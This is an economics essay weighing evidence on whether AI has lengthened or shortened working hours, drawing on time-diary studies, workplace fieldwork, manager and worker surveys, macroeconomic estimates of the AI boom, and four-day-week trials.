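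The researchers compared occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 25th. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working time in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed ones. From 2004 to 2023, a period that includes older kinds of AI, greater exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. That figure fell by about half when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between occupations. The extra hours came mostly from time spent socialising, relaxing and travelling, and less from screen time.

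Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for the increase in hours. AI can make an hour of work more valuable, which gives people a reason to work longer. It can also help employers monitor staff. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours rose more in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring. Finally, workers may not receive enough of the gain to afford more free time. The increase in hours was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, which lets owners keep the gain. It was also larger where firms competed hard for customers, which passes the gain on through lower prices or better products.

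The last explanation fits the history of working hours, since Americans took more time off when their pay was rising. But the 3.75-hour estimate is hard to believe as an effect of ChatGPT. The diaries end in 2023, and even at the end of 2024 generative AI was saving the average worker only 34 minutes a week. Occupational exposure scores are also a rough guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues found that they explain only about half of the variation in use between workers. Other changes in office jobs after the pandemic could account for part of the increase.

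From April to December 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw how AI can lengthen the working day as they observed and interviewed staff at an American technology company with 200 employees. Counts, writing for the university, reports that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. According to the extracts in Willison (2026), staff wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, ran several AI agents at once, and revived long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background.

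Fieldwork at one technology company cannot show how common this is, but it picks up extra work that payroll and official records of hours miss, such as checking on an AI agent after dinner. This work may also be less voluntary than it looks. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) reports that 57% of employees in a British survey by Owl Labs, which makes video-conferencing equipment, said AI had increased the output expected of them.

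### Who says the day got shorter

Managers have reported the opposite. In November 2026, 43% of British directors and senior managers said AI had reduced their daily working time (Ingham, 2026, *AI has cut daily working time*). The figure was 40% in the United States and 29% in France. The research firm Nielsen questioned 1,701 leaders in seven countries, 350 of them in Britain. *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (Business Quarter, 2026) confirms that monday.com, which sells software for managing work, commissioned the survey.

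The headline of *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) added that most "normal workers" disagree. The monday.com survey cannot support that comparison, because it questioned only leaders. However, 83% of the British leaders said speed of output had become more important in judging employees. Employees judged on speed have a reason to start the next task when they finish one, so they might not be going home early.

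The managers' own gains were also mixed. In Britain, 60% spent less time on administration such as emails and status updates, but 44% spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output. More than half said that finding and testing worthwhile uses of AI took more effort than it saved. The survey asked managers for their impressions and did not check their hours.

Some employees appear to be shortening their own day without an agreement. Royle, in *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, reports research by Zoom, the video-meeting company, suggesting that workers use AI to free up 30 minutes a day for errands and exercise. That would be two and a half hours a week, slightly more than American users say AI saves them in total. In the Danish survey, by contrast, fewer than one user in ten took extra breaks or leisure. Zoom sells AI tools and has an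 interest in showing that they save time, but workers may also be reluctant to admit taking personal time during the working day.

The evidence of extra leisure is better outside paid work. Blank, Schubert and Zhang used records of what households did online rather than people's memories. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent considerably more time on leisure browsing, while their time on productive online tasks did not change. They used ChatGPT mainly to do unpaid tasks more efficiently. People can keep the time they save at home because no employer fills it with more work.

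### The effect on the whole economy

So far, AI has raised American output mainly by adding to spending rather than by making workers more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of that went on imports, which do not add to American output, so this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

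AI has also pushed up share prices, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman concludes that this extra spending has mattered more than the data centres. By Furman's estimate, the two booms together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that this is the result of one model and "not the definitive truth".

The 0.6% does not make shorter hours possible, because it comes from extra spending and extra work rather than higher productivity. The boom has also added to demand when the economy already had little spare capacity and inflation was already above the Federal Reserve's target. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, reports that memory chips and other inputs to data centres have become more expensive.

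Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. He believes there are early signs of one but calls them "debatable and not large". Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Has AI really raised productivity?), reports that Furman estimated in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Half a per cent of a 40-hour week is 12 minutes, less than a quarter of the 52 minutes that workers say they save.

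Both figures can be right even though they differ. Workers may spend part of the saved time on breaks or on checking AI's work for mistakes, and the rest on tasks that add little to measured output. Furman also describes firms that have hired staff to work out how to use AI, which adds hours before it adds output. He thinks most firms have yet to use AI on a large scale, while perhaps a tenth already get large gains from it.

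Overall productivity has grown faster than AI's contribution alone would suggest, but Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Some of it may not come from better technology. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure rose by just 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. That measure removes the effects of extra equipment and of working people and machines harder. If people produce more per hour because they work more intensely, a shorter week would partly compensate them for that effort rather than share out a gain that required no extra work.

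Furman is optimistic about future productivity growth because businesses use only a fraction of what existing models can do. He expects it to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5% a year, productivity would take about nine years to rise by the 25% that a four-day week requires, and workers would have to go without real pay rises throughout. At 10%, it would take a little over two years.

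### Pay or time

Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, expects employers to assign new tasks to fill any time that AI frees. According to *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026), he told Fortune that businesses cannot afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours. Workers could press for a different outcome, but how hard they press would depend on whether they prefer time or money.

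In a 2018 study with Kronos, a maker of timekeeping software, the workplace researcher Schawbel asked 3,000 employees in eight countries how many days a week they would like to work if their pay stayed the same. The most popular answer was four days, with 34%. Five days came second, with 28%, even though a shorter week would not have reduced their pay. Only 4% wanted to stop working altogether. The question does not show how many would give up a pay rise for a day off.

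A trial run by 4 Day Week Global with university researchers gave more than 900 workers at 33 companies a four-day week at full pay for six months. Afterwards, 42% said they would need a rise of 26% to 50% to go back to five days, and 13% said no amount would be enough. Going from four days to five means 25% more work, so at least 55% valued the fifth day at more than their daily pay on the four-day week.

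That probably overstates how many workers would choose time over money. People tend to ask for more to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it, and these workers had just had six months of long weekends. Only about a tenth of British workers want shorter hours if that means a pay cut, according to figures FitzRoy and Jin report. A productivity gain would let employers offer a choice between a pay rise and a shorter week at current pay. Since neither option cuts pay, the share choosing time would probably be higher than a tenth, though lower than in the trial.
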